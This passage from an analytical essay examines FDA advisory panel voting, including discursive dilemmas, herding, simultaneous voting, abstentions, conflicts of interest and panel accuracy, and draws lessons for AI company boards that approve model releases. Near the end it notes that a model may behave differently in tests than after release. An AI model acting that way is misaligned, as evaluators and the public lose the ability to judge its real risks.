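The Medtronic votes only resemble a discursive dilemma, in that the panel accepted safety and effectiveness but opposed the device. In a true dilemma, each member's answer on the conclusion follows from their answers on the premises. All 13 members accepted that the device was safe. If they had judged that its benefits outweighed its risks whenever they judged it both safe and effective, the vote on benefits and risks would have repeated the seven-to-six vote on effectiveness.

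At least one member must have found the device safe and effective without concluding that its benefits outweighed its risks. These positions are consistent, because a treatment can have a real effect that is too small to justify an operation. Weighing benefits against risks requires judging how large each is, which the answers on safety and effectiveness do not determine.

In 2013 a panel reached the opposite combination on CardioMEMS, a sensor implanted in an artery of the lung to monitor heart failure. The panel voted seven to four that the device had not been shown to be effective, but six to four, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. Only four members had voted that it was effective, so at least two of the six who then voted in its favour were not applying a rule that a device must be both safe and effective. They may have thought that a probable benefit justified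 a low risk, even though the evidence fell short of the FDA's standard.

A more recent panel reviewed a heart shunt made by V-Wave, a small implant that relieves pressure in the hearts of people with heart failure. The panel voted 9 to 6 that the shunt was safe, but 15 to 0 against the device. The two votes are consistent, because a device can be safe and still do too little good.

Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, examined 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. In 136 of the 521 votes, the member was confident that the device was safe but not that it was effective, or the reverse. In these cases, 76 votes were against the device, 43 were for it and 17 were abstentions. If voting for a device had strictly required confidence in both its safety and its effectiveness, none of the 43 could have been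 cast.

An FDA template for approval documents summarises the law as requiring all three conditions for approval. The panel's three questions are therefore better understood as premises, and approval as a conclusion on which device panels no longer vote. For Medtronic and CardioMEMS, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion would both have led to a no. One premise failed in each case, and at most six of 13 members accepted all three for Medtronic and at most four of 11 for CardioMEMS. The FDA nevertheless approved both devices.

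An AI board would face the same question of balance. It might find that a model's safeguards work well and still have to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. If the charter uses the premise-based procedure, it should list that judgment as a separate premise, since the board cannot derive it from findings about capabilities and safeguards.

### Who dissents and who abstains

In the 49 meetings that Maisel-Campbell and colleagues studied, 69% of individual votes favoured the device, but 88% of panels did. Panels had between six and 18 voting members. Only one of the 49 final votes was a tie, a three-to-three split in October 2013 that the chair broke in the device's favour.

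Members who were neither doctors nor statisticians, such as engineers and ethicists, had more than twice the odds of voting against a device rather than for it, compared with doctors. Members who had attended more meetings were also more likely to vote no. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues suggest that experience makes people more confident in their criticism. If so, a company that often replaces its board members may lose some of the dissent it needs.

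On average, statisticians made up 16% of the members of panels that voted unanimously and 11% of divided panels. They also spoke the most. They may have helped the others understand the trials, or the others may have deferred to them. Either explanation fits the data, and an AI board with one respected testing expert would face the same uncertainty about its own unanimous votes.

*A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making* (Broniatowski, 2010) found that panel members with the same medical specialty tended to speak and vote alike. This fits the earlier warning about correlated errors, although experts may also agree because they are right.

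Abstentions are uncommon, but their frequency varies with the sample:

| Votes | Share of abstentions |
|---|---|
| Drug and device panels, 1999–2016 | 2.5% |
| Device panels before the 2010 reform, from 2005 | 2.7% |
| Device panels after the reform, to 2016 | 5.6% |
| Final votes of device panels, 2011–2016 | 7.1% |

If each of nine directors abstained independently, about 20% of votes would include at least one abstention at the lowest of these rates, and about 48% would at the highest. A charter's rule on abstentions would therefore matter fairly often.

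Device panel members who abstained tended to speak more than those who voted yes, which suggests that they were neither uninformed nor uninterested. Members who had doubts about either safety or effectiveness, but not both, abstained 12.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for other members. Many abstentions therefore probably reflected mixed feelings about the device, and this weakens the case for leaving abstentions out of the count.

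Members' financial interests have caused more public controversy. In 2005 a committee of 32 narrowly supported two painkillers, Vioxx and Bextra. The New York Times then found that ten members had financial ties to drug companies, as Urfalino and Costa recount. The margins were so small that the result could have depended on whether those ten took part.

The wider evidence on financial ties is mixed. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their financial ties did. But the FDA excludes people with large conflicts unless it grants a waiver, so these results are weak evidence of how a director would vote if a successful release would raise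 the value of their shares.

### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA committees usually voted one at a time, so later voters heard the earlier votes. The agency feared *herding*, in which people follow earlier votes instead of their own judgment. It switched to *simultaneous voting*, in which all members vote before anyone sees a result. Unanimous votes then became much rarer.

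Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs between 1996 and 2014. Panel members were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. The difference alone does not prove herding, because the drugs under review may also have changed.

Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model of how members vote. They used the simultaneous votes, in which nobody could follow anyone else, to help estimate how accurate and how cautious members were. They used the exact order of the votes cast in turn to estimate how often members had followed their colleagues. About half of the members took colleagues' earlier votes into account, with temporary members more likely to do so (55%) than regular ones (38%). About 9% of votes cast in turn went against the member's own judgment. On a board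 of nine, that would be a little under one vote per decision, enough to change a close result.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It covers 563 meetings and 1,091 questions between 1999 and 2016, in which the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%. It argues that people who expect to hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own have less reason to question those colleagues during the discussion. If everyone votes at once, the discussion is the only chance to learn what the others think.

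To test this, the researchers measured how widely each discussion ranged. They used software that represents words as points in space, with similar words close together, and calculated how spread out the words from each meeting were. Discussions ranged more widely after the change. Members also asked each other more questions by name, and speaking time became more equal. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect of the voting method was too small to distinguish from chance.

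The two explanations can both be true, since people may follow earlier votes and also prepare less when they expect to hear them. Either way, a board should discuss the decision fully before voting and reveal no votes until everyone has voted.

The same study looked at what happened to drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety warning on a drug's label.

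| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug with a boxed warning received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees recommended about the same share of drugs before and after the change, so they do not seem to have reduced false gos simply by recommending against more drugs. But newer drugs had spent less time on the market, and once the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. All committees changed their method at the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. The researchers could not count false no-gos, because a drug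 that the FDA rejects on a committee's advice rarely reaches patients.

Speaking order can still affect votes when members vote simultaneously. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, studied divided votes on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at once. If members were simply herding, later speakers would be less likely to end up in the minority, but the study left out unanimous votes, where herding would be strongest. To avoid such effects, a chair could change the speaking order from one meeting to the next.

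### How accurate the panels are

Newham and Midjord estimated that a member's private information points to the wrong answer about 20% of the time. That corresponds to a competence of 0.8, compared with 0.7 in most of the examples for the board of nine.

This estimate is probably too optimistic. Nobody knows for certain which drugs deserved approval, so the model estimates accuracy largely from how often members agree. If members all make the same mistake because they read the same misleading trial, their agreement still raises the estimate.

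Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimated the accuracy of 15 FDA committees from meetings between 2007 and 2020. They used software to turn what the presenters said into evidence for or against each product, and then modelled when members would stop asking questions and vote. Seven committees had more than an 80% chance of making the right recommendation, and four had less than a 50% chance.

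Each of those four committees did very well at one task, either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poorly at the other. Canen and Iaryczower attribute this almost entirely to how members weighed the two errors rather than to the quality of their information. A committee that rejects many good products may therefore be doing what its members intend, if they consider approving a bad one much worse. These estimates depend heavily on their model, because Canen and Iaryczower did not check them against patients' later outcomes.

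In the simulations, cutting discussion time generally made recommendations much worse. Changing the membership, or letting a majority end the discussion, helped some committees and harmed others. An AI company that gives its board a day to approve a model before launch may therefore lose more accuracy than a better voting threshold could recover.

### How often the agency follows its panels

According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA follows 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority recommendations. Canen and Iaryczower report that it follows 84% of recommendations fully and another 10% in part. Urfalino and Costa report a figure of 70%. The estimates cover different periods, and cases like Medtronic's are hard to classify.

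The margin therefore seems to matter even though the FDA applies no formal threshold. This is partly because unanimous cases tend to be easier, so the agency would often have reached the same decision without a panel. The agency still learns from a divided vote that informed people disagree, and why.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The FDA does not seem to have changed its formal voting procedure in 2025 or 2026, but in September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said that the FDA wanted to move away from having panels vote on individual drugs. Such votes have continued in at least some areas. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that a committee met in July 2026 to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and for melanoma, a skin cancer.

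In the same month, another committee considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to prepare certain peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* gives the vote on two of them as eight to six with one abstention. Eight was a majority of both the 14 votes cast and the 15 members who voted or abstained. If one supporter had abstained instead, the remaining seven would still have been a majority of the votes cast, but not of the 15 members.

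A good voting procedure cannot make up for weak evidence. In *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, Fidler (2026) reports that the committee narrowly backed four peptides in all, despite a lack of substantial evidence that they work or are safe. Fidler calls the result a victory for the agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary.

The panels' membership may soon change more than their rules. On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members with a wider range of views. Members who speak for patients and consumers are not always independent of industry. RAPS's *Patient, consumer reps at FDA adcomms increasingly hold ties to pharma-backed advocacy* reported that at some meetings more than half of these members had connections to organisations with active industry ties.

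### What an AI board can copy

Simultaneous voting is the easiest practice to copy because it takes almost no effort and needs no change to the voting threshold. Dissent is probably harder inside a company than on an FDA panel, because board members have to keep working with the people they oppose. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests that this could make simultaneous voting more valuable on a company board, though it notes that the effect may be smaller in private meetings, where speaking up may already carry less social risk.

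A board could also publish each member's vote and reasons, as the FDA does. But FDA panellists usually have their main job elsewhere, and the company whose product they judge cannot dismiss them for voting no. Publication would therefore work better for a board of outsiders than for one whose members depend on the company's leadership.

FDA panels also have better evidence than AI boards do. The Medtronic panel had two trials comparing the device with a sham procedure, and it still split almost evenly. AI companies have no equivalent trial of whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and a model may behave differently in tests than after release. People who want to misuse a model will also look for ways around its safeguards, a problem with no real parallel in a trial of a blood pressure device. The accuracy of FDA panels is therefore a poor guide to the competence of an AI board.

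An FDA panel advises an agency that does not profit from the product, whereas OpenAI's advisory group advises the company's chief executive. An FDA panel that splits seven to six gives a regulator reason to look again, narrow the approval or demand more data. A company under pressure to launch could treat the same split as permission. If a company's board is only advisory, its charter could require the chief executive to publish a written reason for releasing a model that the board did not support.
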